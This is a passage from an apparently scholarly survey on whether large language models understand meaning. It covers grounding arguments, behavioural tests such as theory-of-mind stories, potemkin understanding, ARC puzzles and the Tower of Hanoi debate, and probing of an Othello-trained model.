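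The definition of a "stochastic parrot" allows for new combinations, so new sentences don't refute it. People often take the phrase to mean that models only repeat what they have read. That would be false, since Millière and Buckner report that models produce text that is not in their training data and can memorise only a limited amount. The word "haphazardly" in the definition is harder to defend for models that can solve long problems with checkable answers. The words "without any reference to meaning" repeat the conclusion of the octopus argument and are only as strong as that argument.

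Readers do tend to supply meaning. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, call this "linguistic pareidolia", after the habit of seeing faces in clouds. They add that people might still be right to attribute some mental abilities to a machine. Because of this tendency, a reader's impression is poor evidence of whether a model understands. Potts, Icard and colleagues (2021) were less sceptical than Bender and her co-authors were that year. In *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, they knew of no decisive reason to think either that future models would understand language or that they could not.

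### What program code can reveal

Bender and Koller give a second example with fewer distractions than the octopus. A model is trained on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, with no record of what the programs do when run, and is then asked to run a program. They admit that the test is absurdly unfair but say that this is the point, because a system that knew what Java means could run the program.

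Colleagues pointed out to them that shared code includes tests, in which programmers write down what a piece of code should produce. *Ungrounded Meaning*, a blog post, gives this example in another programming language, Python:

```
a = 3 + 5
assert a == 8
```

The second line stops the program with an error unless *a* equals 8. Programmers mostly write assertions that hold, so a learner that saw many of them could work out what "+" does. Bender and Koller reply that the learner's designers would first have to equip it to recognise and interpret tests. That seems unnecessary, because a network trained to predict the next token lowers its penalty by working out that "8" comes next, even if nobody has told it what a test is.

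Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, asked how much a learner could get from assertions. They let it put any number of pairs of expressions to an oracle, which answers truthfully whether the two have the same value in a given context. No real collection of text is so helpful. After finitely many questions, the learner has to produce a representation of each expression, μ(*e*). A second program, δ, cannot consult the oracle and has to tell from the representations whether two expressions are equal. The learner succeeds if, for every context κ and every two expressions that are valid there,

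*e* and *e*′ have the same value in κ ⇔ δ(μ(*e*), μ(*e*′) | κ) is true

A single error in any context counts as failure.

Merrill and colleagues prove that the learner can succeed if every expression in the language has the same value wherever it is valid, as in simple arithmetic. To represent "2 + 6", the learner goes through all possible strings in a fixed order, querying whether each has the same value as "2 + 6", and stops at the first that does. It gets "no" for "0", "1" and so on, and "yes" for "8", so it records the position of "8" in the list. It records the same position for "3 + 5", so δ can determine that the two expressions are equal. The search always ends, because at worst it reaches the expression itself.

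The proof fails when an expression can change its value with the context, as variables in code and pronouns in English do. Merrill and colleagues use programs like this one:

```
def leq():
    return 1000 < M
print(leq())
```

*M* is a fixed number that the learner doesn't know, and it may be infinite. Other programs in the language have other numbers in place of 1000. Suppose the learner asks whether `leq()` equals `True` in the programs with 10, 100 and 1000, and the answer is yes each time. *M* could still be either infinite or 1001. In the program with 1001, `leq()` is true if *M* is infinite and false if *M* is 1001, and the learner can't tell which. The same problem arises with larger numbers, so no finite number of questions is enough.

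The theorem is correct, but it shows less about text than the paper's title suggests. It requires the learner to answer perfectly for numbers of any size. If the numbers never exceed a million, the learner can halve the range with each question, so it needs only about 20 of them. Merrill and colleagues mention this in a footnote. A learner that could run the programs, but not read *M*, would also fail, because each run reveals only whether one number is below *M*. Since that kind of grounding would not help, the obstacle is finite evidence about something unbounded.

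Merrill and colleagues expect English to be harder than code because what "that" refers to can depend on things no text mentions, but they do not claim to have proved anything about natural languages. Even in their positive result, the learner knows that "2 + 6" and "3 + 5" are equivalent without knowing what the number eight is. They say that if meaning requires picking out things in the world, an ungrounded system does not have it.

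### Meaning as a place among other concepts

Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill (2022) deny that meaning requires a link to things in the world. Their examples, according to Millière and Buckner, include "justice" and "perpetual motion machine", which are meaningful even though one cannot point to justice and there are no perpetual motion machines. On their view, which philosophers call conceptual role semantics, such a concept gets its meaning from its connections with other concepts. Someone who understands "perpetual motion machine" can infer that it would run without fuel and that physicists say nobody can build one. People's writing is full of such inferences, so a model could learn them from text.

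There is evidence that models do learn how concepts are related. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe an experiment in which Patel and Pavlick gave GPT-3 some colour names, each with the amounts of red, green and blue that a screen uses to display it. GPT-3 then did well at giving the amounts for other colour names. It had learned roughly how colours relate to one another, although it had never seen one.

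But an arrangement alone does not determine what its parts refer to. Suppose someone knows only how the compass directions are related, such as that east is opposite west and a quarter-turn clockwise from north. If we rotated all the labels by 90 degrees, these relations would still hold, but each word would refer to a different direction. Adding that the sun rises in the east helps only if "sun" already refers to the sun. Coelho Mollo and Millière object more generally that indefinitely many networks of concepts are coherent, so something besides coherence has to connect at least part of a network to our world.

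Conceptual role semantics has other difficulties. If a concept's meaning depends on all its connections, changing one belief may change the meaning of every word. Ned Block's version also included connections to perception and action, which a model trained only on text lacks. Millière and Buckner add that statistical patterns might imitate inferences without being inferences.

The reply works best where there is little to know beyond the relations. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that relations may be enough for words such as "and" and "or". The same may be true of the names of chess pieces. A text-only model that had learned all the rules of chess might mean as much by "knight" as a person who plays by post, but relations alone could not let it mean as much by "coconut" as a person does.

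### Reference inherited from human speakers

Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen (2024) argue that a model's words can refer to things because people's words do. Millière and Buckner trace the idea to Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam, who held that a name is first attached to a thing and then passes from speaker to speaker, even if later speakers know little about the thing. Someone who has only heard that Feynman was "some physicist" still refers to him by using his name, and would even if they wrongly believed he was a chemist. If a language model counts as a member of the linguistic community, its words could refer in the same way. O's word "coconut" would then refer to coconuts, because he got it from A and B.

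Kripke held that someone who learns a name must intend to use it as the person they learned it from did, and it is unclear whether a language model can intend anything. Millière and Buckner report several answers. Koch argues that a language model's design, which makes it continue the patterns of use in its training text, takes the place of this intention. Pepp thinks borrowing a name requires no intention, since even mechanical repetition can pass it on.

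Lederman and Mahowald compare language models to other technologies for passing on culture, and say that the models' output gets its meaning from the people who wrote the training text. They acknowledge that their view has difficulty explaining how a model can draw a picture out of typed characters and invent a name for one of its parts, since nobody could have passed that name down. They suggest that if beliefs and intentions give the most workable explanation of what a model does, then the model has them. This position is close to Dennett's view of chess programs.

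Inherited reference is a good answer to the claim that a model's output only looks like meaningful language, but it does little to show that the model understands. A photocopy of a letter about uranium is also about uranium, yet the photocopier doesn't understand the letter. Bender and Koller defined understanding as working out what a speaker wants to convey, and a system can pass on words without doing that.

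### Functions acquired in training

Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish five things people mean by grounding: connecting words to objects in the world, to sensory and motor states, to other words, to an understanding shared with a listener, or to a store of facts. They argue that only the connection to objects solves Harnad's problem, because the other four connect one representation to another. A robot's internal image of a horse, for example, must itself be about horses before it can make the word "horse" about them.

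On one account, an internal state is about a thing only if it has both a causal link to that thing and a history that gives it the function of tracking it. Smoke carries information about fire, but it does not represent fire and cannot be mistaken. Some cells in the visual part of the brain respond to edges, and evolution preserved them because they do. Detecting edges is therefore their function, and a cell that fires when there is no edge misrepresents what is there.

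Language models are causally linked to the world through people. Most of us have never been near enriched uranium, but our thoughts are about it because we learned of it from others, and a model is linked to it in the same way. It is harder to find a function that makes a model's false statements count as failures. Suppose that many web pages call Sydney the capital of Australia. A model trained only to predict text does what it was trained to do when it continues one of those pages with "Sydney". If people then rank its answers for truthfulness, they will rank "Sydney" below "Canberra", which is the actual capital. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that this further training gives the model the function of producing true statements, so that a false one is a failure by a standard that depends on the world.

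One objection is that people reward what they believe to be true, so the model's function might be to say what they will approve of, even when it is false. Training on problems with checkable answers avoids part of this difficulty, because whether code passes its tests doesn't depend on what anyone thinks. Even then, a function of the whole model does not show that any particular internal state represents, say, Canberra, and researchers have to look inside the network for that. Coelho Mollo and Millière claim only that states like these can be about the world, and take no position on whether the models understand.

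### Recent sceptical views

Ilker Yildirim and L. A. Paul take a middle position in *From task structures to world models* (2024). They grant language models "instrumental knowledge", which a system gains by using word prediction as an instrument. They contrast this with people's "worldly knowledge", which they connect with structured mental models of things and causes. They think a language model might recover worldly knowledge to some degree where its tasks require it.

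Mariel Goddu, Alva Noë and Evan Thompson replied in *LLMs don't know anything* (2024) that even this concedes too much, because it treats a language model as an agent that knows things when it is only a model. They also deny that the ability to predict could produce an understanding of causes. This second objection has some merit. A falling barometer predicts a storm, but pushing the needle down doesn't cause one, and someone who only watched barometers and the weather might never find that out. However, people also write about what happened when they intervened. A model could learn from a physics book, as most people do, that moving the needle doesn't affect the weather.

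In *The Meaning of Context and Co-text for Human Understanding*, Durt distinguishes context from "co-text", which is the text surrounding a word. Context includes the situation, the speaker's purpose and the shared life that makes words useful. His example is the shehnai, an Indian wind instrument. The computer scientist Christopher Manning had argued that someone told only that a shehnai resembles an oboe has learned part of the word's meaning, and that language models learn meanings in the same way. Durt replies that the listener learns something because they already understand "oboe", and that they understand it because they grasped people and things before they had any words. He concludes that language models understand nothing because they have only co-text.

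But Durt does not think models are parrots. The patterns they learn come from people using language in real situations, so those patterns can make up for much of the missing context. He thinks we should ask how much of it the patterns can make up for, and experiments can help answer that question.

### Models trained on images and by acting

Most leading models no longer fit Bender and Koller's definition of a language model. Van Duijn and colleagues use the term for systems that may also process images and tool commands, and describe agents that adapt their behaviour to feedback on their actions. Bender and Koller said that meaning could conceivably be learned from text combined with grounding data, to the extent that the data reflects what speakers intend. In one of their examples, a model has seen text and photographs but nothing that connects them, and someone asks it how many dogs in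 a picture are jumping. Training on pictures with captions provides that connection. Likewise, a model that runs the code it writes, and is rewarded in training when the code works, gets the information missing from the Java example. The premise that the system has seen only form is therefore false of these models.

Durt expects that connecting a model to cameras and motors would change little, because their signals would reach it as more data related to other data, which he counts as more co-text. But a human brain also receives only nerve signals. If sensors cannot take a machine beyond co-text, Durt needs to explain how eyes take us beyond it. He could say that the world matters to a baby before it learns any words, but that would be an argument about what kind of being is learning rather than about text.

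Coelho Mollo and Millière also doubt that images are enough, for a different reason. They imagine implants that record everything millions of people see, hear and do throughout their lives, and a network that learns to predict how such recordings continue. The network would connect the word "football" to the sight of a pitch and the movements of a kick. But like a text-only model, it would still be predicting records of other people's contact with the world, and its states would still need the function of representing that world. They conclude that images and a body are neither necessary nor sufficient for words to refer.

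A system that acts can observe the effects of its own actions, which the recordings don't include. An agent that changes a line of code and sees a test fail has intervened and observed the result, which answers part of the objection about causes. This gives it good grounding for words such as "file", "loop" and "error". For "rope" and "coconut", it may have only text and other people's photographs, unless it also controls a robot.

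Harnad's premise that symbols need a connection to something other than symbols still holds, and these models have such connections for some of their words. Bender and Koller's point about intent also partly holds, since a photograph of a window does not show that the speaker is cold and wants it shut. A model can get evidence of what speakers intend when they correct its misunderstandings. Bender and Koller also say that a system could learn more of what words mean from records of whether a conversation succeeded.

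## Behavioural tests of language models

Suppose a language model gets 95% on an economics exam. If the questions are a fair sample from a larger pool, the model will probably get about 95% of the rest right too. Concluding that it understands economics also requires assuming that nothing could do this well on the exam without being able to use the same ideas elsewhere. This assumption is less safe for language models than for people. It is usually safe for people because examiners know how students go wrong and write questions that catch them.

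A model may do well on a test because the questions were in its training data. The exact wording need not have been there, since a model can sometimes piece an answer together from similar questions. Models can also use shortcuts. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell illustrates this in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* (2026) with a problem about counting kiwis. Oliver picks 44 on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are rather small. The total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, whatever their size, but a model that had learned that every number in a school problem gets used would subtract the five. Researchers at Apple found in 2025 that all the models they tested did substantially worse on problems with irrelevant details like this one. According to Science News' *AI’s understanding and reasoning skills can’t be assessed by current tests*, researchers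 who tested 11 models found that changing the order of multiple-choice answers could also affect scores.

Another problem is that psychologists and examiners have usually checked their tests only on people. A test has construct validity if it measures the general ability that its designers want to measure. A medical exam may have construct validity for human students, who can hardly memorise thousands of facts without learning to use some of them, but not for a system with a far better memory.

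### Clever Hans and Mitchell's six principles

In 1904 a horse called Clever Hans was famous in Germany for answering questions by tapping a hoof. He appeared to do arithmetic, tell the time and name the composers of pieces of music. People suspected that his trainer was signalling to him, but Hans could still answer when the trainer was away, and an official study concluded that his abilities were genuine. In 1907 the psychologist Oscar Pfungst found that Hans could not answer if the questioner didn't know the answer or was out of his sight. Hans had learned to stop tapping when people's expressions changed slightly at the right number. Pfungst's own expression changed even when he tried to prevent it.

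Giving Hans more sums would not have exposed the trick, because he would have got those right too. Removing the trainer ruled out only one explanation. Pfungst succeeded because he asked what else could produce the right answers, and then tested Hans without it.

Mitchell retells the story in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, based on a lecture she gave in December 2025. She argues there that AI researchers should borrow methods from people who study babies and animals, which also cannot explain themselves reliably. Mitchell published her six principles in 2026 as *Six principles for evaluating cognitive capabilities in AI models*:

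1. Be aware of your own tendency to see human traits in other things.
2. Be sceptical of hypotheses, including your own, and run control experiments for other strategies that could produce the same behaviour.
3. Vary the test items, to see whether the ability is robust and general.
4. Be curious about the mechanism behind a score.
5. Distinguish competence from performance.
6. Analyse failures, and welcome negative results.

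She thinks that control experiments matter most and that AI researchers largely neglect them. Her example of how controls should work is a long dispute about babies. In 2007 psychologists reported that babies preferred a puppet that helped another puppet up a hill to one that pushed it down. In 2012 a second group noticed that the climbing puppet had bounced when it reached the top. When they varied the bouncing, the babies chose whichever puppet appeared with it. The first group replied with new experiments, and in 2024 a replication across 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper.

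Mitchell and Martha Lewis applied the third principle to GPT-3 and its successors, which had done well on analogies between strings of letters. If *abc* changes to *abd*, for example, *pqrs* should change to *pqrt*. Mitchell and Lewis made up alphabets in which some letters swapped places or symbols replaced letters. People solved the new problems about as well as the old ones, but the models did substantially worse.

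### Stories about false beliefs

Psychologists use "theory of mind" for the ability to keep track of what others believe, want and know. They usually test it with a short story in which Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box while she is away. They then ask the child where Sally will look for the marble when she comes back. A child who answers "in the basket" has separated what Sally believes from what is true. Children develop this ability at around four to six years old.

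Michal Kosinski reported in 2023 that some of OpenAI's models could pass such tests. According to Keller and Eisenmann, he guarded against memorised stories by having a research assistant who did not know the hypothesis write 40 new ones. A model got credit for a story only if it answered eight versions of it correctly. In some versions the character knew the truth, so a model that always named the original hiding place would fail. GPT-4 solved 75% of the tasks, about as many as six-year-old children.

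Tomer Ullman showed in the same year that small changes could make models fail such tests after passing the originals. In one standard story, a character finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", so she expects it to contain chocolate. Ullman made the bag transparent so that the character could see the popcorn, but GPT-3.5 still answered that she would expect chocolate. This suggests that the model had learned the usual pattern of such stories.

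Pi and colleagues (2025) offered a different explanation. When they stated what the change implied, for example that she could see what was in the bag, many of the errors disappeared. On their account, the models could track beliefs but did not reliably infer what a person can see through transparent plastic, which is still a failure of understanding.

In a broader study, James Strachan and colleagues (2024) compared language models with 1,907 people on several kinds of theory-of-mind test. GPT-4 matched people on false beliefs and beat them on irony. Critics answered that the published tests had probably been in GPT-4's training text. Keller and Eisenmann report that GPT-4 scored about ten percentage points below people on a set of questions that other researchers wrote from scratch.

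Newer models have largely mastered the simple stories. According to *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026), GPT-5 and a Claude model, both writing out their reasoning before answering, made no errors on the Sally story and two modified versions of it. The researchers warn that, because the test is so famous, a model might still pass by recognising its general structure. Researchers writing in *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) point out that most evaluations count only correct answers, although people also make characteristic mistakes. For example, adults who know where an object is tend to overestimate how likely a misinformed character is to look there. A model that never made this mistake might be solving the stories differently from people, although a person who reasoned very carefully might avoid it too.

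Models are often better at identifying what someone believes than at using that belief to predict what the person will do. For example, a model may correctly say that a shopper doesn't know the crisps in the sealed can she has picked up are mouldy, then predict that she will complain instead of paying. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) reports that, on a set of stories like this, one Llama model identified the character's mental state 99.4% of the time but was right on only 27.5% of questions about what the character would do and whether it was reasonable. The gap was much smaller on a second test, at most 8.5 percentage points, and the researchers could partly close it by changing how they ran the models. *DialToM* (2026) reports that all 14 models it tested on conversations were better at working out the speakers' states of mind than at using them to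 forecast what would come next. Gemini 3 Pro had the smallest gap.

Games test the use of beliefs more directly, and a model cannot succeed by recalling how a story ends. Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, had people and models play two games. In the first, the player was an employee who repeatedly chose whether to work or shirk, while a program played an employer who chose whether to inspect. The program anticipated how the player would react to its choices. GPT-5 earned about as much as people did. The second game was rock-paper-scissors against opponents that reasoned to different depths. Meaningless letters replaced the names of the three moves so that the models could not rely on patterns learned from text. GPT-5 adapted to the more sophisticated opponents and did better than people.

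These are good grounds for saying that GPT-5 (August 2025) could use information about an opponent's likely thinking, but they do not show that it had a special faculty for thinking about minds. In *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) examined two smaller models and found that parts of the network track any mismatch between a representation and the world. These parts also respond to an outdated photograph, even though a photograph has no beliefs.

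### "Potemkin understanding"

Someone who can explain what a haiku is can usually recognise one. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* that exams rely on this kind of connection. A person who wrongly thinks that the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables will give a wrong definition and write wrong poems, so one question exposes the mistake.

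To make this precise, let *X* be all the definitions and examples that bear on a concept. An interpretation of the concept is a function *f* that marks each member of *X* as valid (1) or invalid (0). Let *c* be the correct interpretation and *H* the set of interpretations that people actually have. A "keystone" is a minimal set of questions, *S*, for which

if *f* is in *H* and *f*(*x*) = *c*(*x*) for every *x* in *S*, then *f* = *c*

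A person who gets the keystone right therefore has the whole concept right. This may not hold for an interpretation outside *H*, and a language model's interpretation may be outside it. If a model gets the keystone right but some other *x* wrong, Mancoridis and colleagues call that *x* a potemkin, after the villages that were only façades.

In one test, GPT-4o correctly explained that in an ABAB rhyming scheme the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. It then had to complete a four-line poem that was missing the last word of its third line. The first, second and fourth lines ended in "out", "frost" and "lost", so the missing word had to rhyme with "out", as "about" does. GPT-4o chose "soft", but when asked whether "out" rhymes with "soft", it correctly said no. Perhaps it was following the sound of "frost" and "lost", which "soft" nearly matches.

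Mancoridis and colleagues used the definition as the keystone and tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models gave correct definitions 94.2% of the time. For each concept that a model had defined correctly, the researchers then asked it to classify examples, to produce an example that met certain constraints, and to edit an example so that it did or did not fit. The potemkin rate is the share of these answers that were wrong. For classification they doubled it, so that guessing between two options scores 1:

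potemkin rate = 2 × (1 − accuracy)

The overall rates were 0.55 for classifying, 0.40 for producing and 0.40 for editing. Because of the doubling, 0.55 means that the models misclassified about 27% of the examples, while guessing would have misclassified half. GPT-4o also contradicted itself about 32% of the time, by rejecting its own examples or accepting its own non-examples, but the reasoning model o3-mini did so less than 2% of the time.

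The models did make these errors, but the claim that no human could make them is less secure, because Mancoridis and colleagues did not give the same tasks to people. Students often recite definitions they can't apply. Some items were also debatable, such as whether the writer of a Reddit post shows a particular psychological bias. The researchers settled that question by a majority of three experts, so a model that disagreed with the majority may not have misunderstood the bias. The rhyme is a better example because the answer is not in doubt, and most people who could explain the rhyme scheme would have got it right.

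### Abstract puzzles

François Chollet, a computer scientist, designed the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus in 2019 to test whether a system can learn a new rule from very little experience. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid and get every cell right.

In one puzzle, each grid has three rows of three cells, with one grey cell in each row. The position of the grey cell determines the colour of the whole output row. Models usually receive the colours as digits, with 0 for black, 3 for green and 5 for grey. If the examples show that a grey cell on the right makes the row green, then 0 0 5 becomes 3 3 3. Other puzzles have different rules, such as cutting out whatever is inside the largest rectangle.

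OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5% on a version of the original test, now known as ARC-AGI-1, in late 2024, at a computing cost of nearly $5,000 per puzzle. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet and colleagues, 2025) reports that o3 scored 3% on the test's much harder successor. By November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 95.8% on the harder test.

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the fixed grids with small interactive environments, where the solver has to discover what to do by acting. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every environment and leading models scored under 1%. In the organisers' results from that November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on a set-up adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% on the standard one (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, 2026).

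These gains are hard to explain by memorised answers, because the organisers withhold test puzzles. Developers can train models on large numbers of similar puzzles, which researchers have written programs to generate. But a model trained this way must still find the rule of each new puzzle, so the scores are strong evidence of functional understanding within this kind of task.

A model may produce a correct grid by following an unintended rule. Mitchell's group tested o3 and models from Anthropic and Google on simpler puzzles, each built around a concept such as "inside" and "outside", and asked them to state the rule in words. When their grids were correct, the models stated the intended rule about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% for people. In one puzzle, nearly everyone noticed that the rule involved horizontal and vertical shapes, but Gemini's rule relied on the numerical values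 of the digits that stood for colours. People saw the coloured grids and never saw those digits. The models' stated rules nearly always matched their grids, which makes it more likely that the models had used those rules.

In *PotARCin*, Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026) combined these puzzles with the idea of potemkins. They asked five leading models from early 2026 to use each puzzle's rule in five ways: writing a program for it, judging whether pairs of grids followed it, inventing a new pair, repairing a faulty one, and working backwards from an output to a possible input. On 400 ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, the models' success rates for all five together were 25 to 52 percentage points lower than for the ordinary task. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 did about equally well on the ordinary task, but Gemini succeeded at all five on 58% of the puzzles and Claude on 38%. On 50 newly written puzzles,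 no model succeeded at all five more than 8% of the time.

Part of this drop is arithmetic. If a model had an 85% chance of succeeding at each use, and the chances were independent, it would succeed at all five only 0.85⁵ ≈ 44% of the time. To separate this effect from a lack of breadth, Beger and colleagues retested GPT-5.4 on 20 puzzles where it had succeeded at everything. At least one failure occurred in 25.5% of trials with five different uses and in 20.2% of trials that repeated a single use five times. Most of the failures therefore came from inconsistency between attempts, though changing the use revealed some additional ones.

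Beger and colleagues also found that models often wrote a correct program for a rule and then gave an answer inconsistent with it, so they had found the rule but did not apply it reliably. But each question came in a fresh conversation, so a model could not consult its earlier program, and most models ran with little time to reason. The researchers checked that at least one colleague could solve each new puzzle in the ordinary way, but they did not measure how often people succeed at all five uses. These models performed unevenly at low effort, but the results do not show how GPT-6.2 Astra would do with more time.

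### When a failure misleads

Psychologists distinguish competence (having an ability) from performance (showing it on a particular task). Jean Piaget found that babies under about nine months do not search for a toy hidden under a cloth, and concluded that they do not understand that it still exists. Many later researchers think that these babies do understand this, but forget the toy or cannot coordinate the movements to get it.

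Language models can fail for similarly indirect reasons. Mitchell's group found that models did badly on the grid puzzles when given pictures instead of digits. The models sometimes stated the right rule but misjudged the size of the grid. In the game between employee and employer, GPT-4.1 averaged 18.5 points when Sohail and colleagues asked only for its choice. When they first asked it to predict the employer's move, it averaged 27.8, about as much as people. The extra question gave it no information about the employer, so it must already have had most of what it needed to play better.

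Strachan and colleagues found both kinds of error on one test. In its stories, someone says something hurtful without knowing a crucial fact, such as calling a friend's curtains horrible when the friend has just bought them. GPT-4 often gave no definite answer on whether the speaker knew, because the story did not state it, and lost marks. When the researchers asked which was more likely, it usually answered correctly. Llama 2 appeared to do better than people on the original question, but further tests suggested that it tended to answer that the speaker didn't know, regardless of the story.

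A public argument over the same issue began in June 2025, when Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*. They tested reasoning models on puzzles of increasing size. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks, the shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. The models did well on small puzzles, but beyond a certain size their accuracy fell to zero. As the puzzles approached that size, the models also wrote less reasoning, although they had room for more. Giving them the solution method did not prevent the collapse in accuracy. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models lacked general problem-solving ability.

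Alex Lawsen, with the help of Anthropic's Claude Opus, replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that the tests had caused the failures. The models had to list every move, and 15 disks take 32,767. At about ten tokens a move, the list would need some 330,000 tokens, but the limit was 64,000. When asked for a program that would print the moves, models wrote one easily. Shojaee and colleagues had also counted failures on versions of a river-crossing puzzle that have no solution. Lawsen later said that the reply had begun as a joke and contained mistakes, but it was right about the impossible crossings.

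The token limit does not explain all the failures. The ten-disk Tower of Hanoi takes 1,023 moves, or roughly 10,000 tokens, and the models were already failing at that size. One model also made a mistake after about four moves of a solvable river-crossing puzzle that takes 11 moves. Writing a program to solve the Tower of Hanoi is only weak evidence of understanding, since the puzzle is a standard textbook exercise.

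But a sudden collapse does not necessarily mean that a model has no grasp of the method. A model that gets each move right 99% of the time will solve five disks, which take 31 moves, in about 73% of attempts (0.99³¹ ≈ 0.73). With ten disks, which take 1,023 moves, it will succeed about once in 29,000 attempts. A person who understood the puzzle perfectly might also slip in that many moves without a board to look at. The Apple results are therefore better evidence that these models could not carry out a long procedure without mistakes than that they did not understand it.

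A failure is good evidence of missing understanding when it persists after testers change the format, give the model enough room to answer and let it use the tools a person would have. They also need to check that people who understand the idea pass under the same conditions. Even then, the failure may show only that the model's understanding has limits, as with Go programs that beat champions but lose to certain simple strategies. A pass is good evidence of functional understanding when the items are new to the model and the testers have ruled out likely shortcuts, but only for the range of cases they tried.

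## A worked case: a language model trained on Othello moves

An internal model is easiest to find in a network when researchers know exactly what to look for, so Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) chose the board game Othello for *Emergent World Representations*. They trained a small language model on lists of moves, without giving it the rules or the board, and then looked for a record of the board in its internal activity. Much of the later debate about world models starts from their results.

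### The game and the training

In Othello, two players, black and white, take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. Four discs fill the centre at the start, black on D4 and E5 and white on D5 and E4, and black moves first. Each new disc must trap at least one opposing disc in an unbroken straight line, in any direction, between itself and another disc of the player's own colour. The player then flips the trapped discs to that colour. A player with no such move misses a turn. When neither player can move, the one with more discs wins.

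The record of a game lists only the squares where the players put their discs, and doesn't mark missed turns. Suppose a game begins C5, C6. Black's disc on C5 traps the white disc on D5 against the black one on E5, so D5 turns black. White's disc on C6 then traps D5 diagonally against E4 and turns it white again. The disc on D5 has changed colour twice, but D5 doesn't appear in the record. If white had played C4 instead, D5 would have stayed black and D4 would have turned white. Late in a game, working out who owns a square can require following dozens of such changes.

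The model had eight layers and about 25 million weights. It used 60 tokens, one for each square outside the centre, and nothing in the tokens indicated that C4 is next to C5. Li and colleagues trained it to predict the next move in 20 million games of random legal moves. It learned only which moves could come next, whereas AlphaZero has the rules built in and learns to win. In games it had not seen, its top choice was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. For a copy trained on about 110,000 championship games, the figure was 5.17%.

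To rule out memorisation, the researchers trained another copy of the model without any game that began with C5. Black has four possible opening moves, so this removed a quarter of the tree of possible games. The new model still chose an illegal move only 0.02% of the time.

### Reading the board with a probe

As the network processes a list of moves, each layer produces a vector of 512 numbers for the latest move. A linear probe takes this vector, *x*, and computes

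*w* · *x* + *b*

where *w* is a list of weights and *b* is a single number. The dot means that the probe multiplies each number in *x* by the matching weight and adds up the results. Suppose the vectors had only three numbers, and a probe for D5 had *w* = (1, 2, −1) and *b* = 0.5, with a positive score meaning black and a negative one white. If *x* is (3, 1, 2), the score is 3 + 2 − 2 + 0.5 = 3.5, so the probe reports a black disc. If *x* is (1, −1, 2), the score is 1 − 2 − 2 + 0.5 = −2.5, and it reports a white one. Researchers find *w* and *b* by training on positions where they know the board, then test the probe on other positions. The real probes compute a score each for black, white and empty and report the highest.

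Linear probes were wrong about at least 20% of squares, not much better than the roughly 27% for a network with random weights. Li and colleagues then tried non-linear probes, which are small two-layer networks, and the error fell to 1.7% at the best layer. Van Duijn and colleagues point out that a probe this powerful might compute the board on its own. The same kind of probe still got a quarter of the squares wrong on the random network, so training must have made the board much easier to recover. But this comparison does not show how much of the computation the probe was still doing.

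Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the network records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), rather than whether it is black or white, which the earlier linear probes were trained to detect. Linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" classified up to 99.6% of squares correctly. These labels suit the task because they make the rule for a legal move the same for both players.

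This small change mattered because a linear probe cannot work out whether a disc is black or white from whether it is "mine" or "yours" and whose turn it is. Let +1 stand for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and let +1 also stand for black's turn and −1 for white's. A disc is black when the two numbers match. For black discs, a linear probe with weights *u* and *v* and bias *b* would need both *u* + *v* + *b* and −*u* − *v* + *b* to be positive, so *b* must be positive. For white discs, it would need both *u* − *v* + *b* and −*u* + *v* + *b* to be negative, so *b* must be negative. No value of *b* meets both conditions, so training the probe on more games would not help.

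High accuracy would be weaker evidence of a world model if one could guess most of the board without tracking flips. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) measured how well one can predict each square from summaries of the moves that leave out flips, such as who played there and how long ago. Against this baseline, the evidence for a world model was strongest in the "mine" and "yours" encoding.

### Changing the board inside the network

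Even a perfect linear probe does not show that the network uses the board to choose its moves, so the researchers also intervened on the encoded board.

After the opening moves C5 and C6, black can play C7, D6, E3 or F4. If the disc on D5 were black instead of white, D6 would become illegal, because a disc there would trap nothing, while B7 and F3 would become legal. No real game can reach this altered board, since white's move to C6 always turns D5 white, so a network that had only memorised which moves follow which would have no memorised answer for it. If someone changes only the network's record of D5, and the network then stops predicting D6 and starts predicting B7 and F3, it is very probably computing the legal moves from that record.

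Li and colleagues ran 2,000 tests of this kind, half with altered boards that could occur in a game and half with boards that could not. They adjusted the network's vectors in small steps until the output of their non-linear probe matched the altered board. They did this at several layers because the next layer sometimes restored the original disc. For an altered board with N legal moves, they took the network's top N predictions and counted the illegal moves included and the legal moves left out. The average was 0.12 errors for reachable boards and 0.06 for unreachable ones. Compared with the same altered boards, the network's original predictions averaged 2.68 and 2.59 errors.

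The linear code makes the change much simpler. Nanda and colleagues just added a multiple of the probe's weights to the vector:

*x*′ = *x* + α*w*

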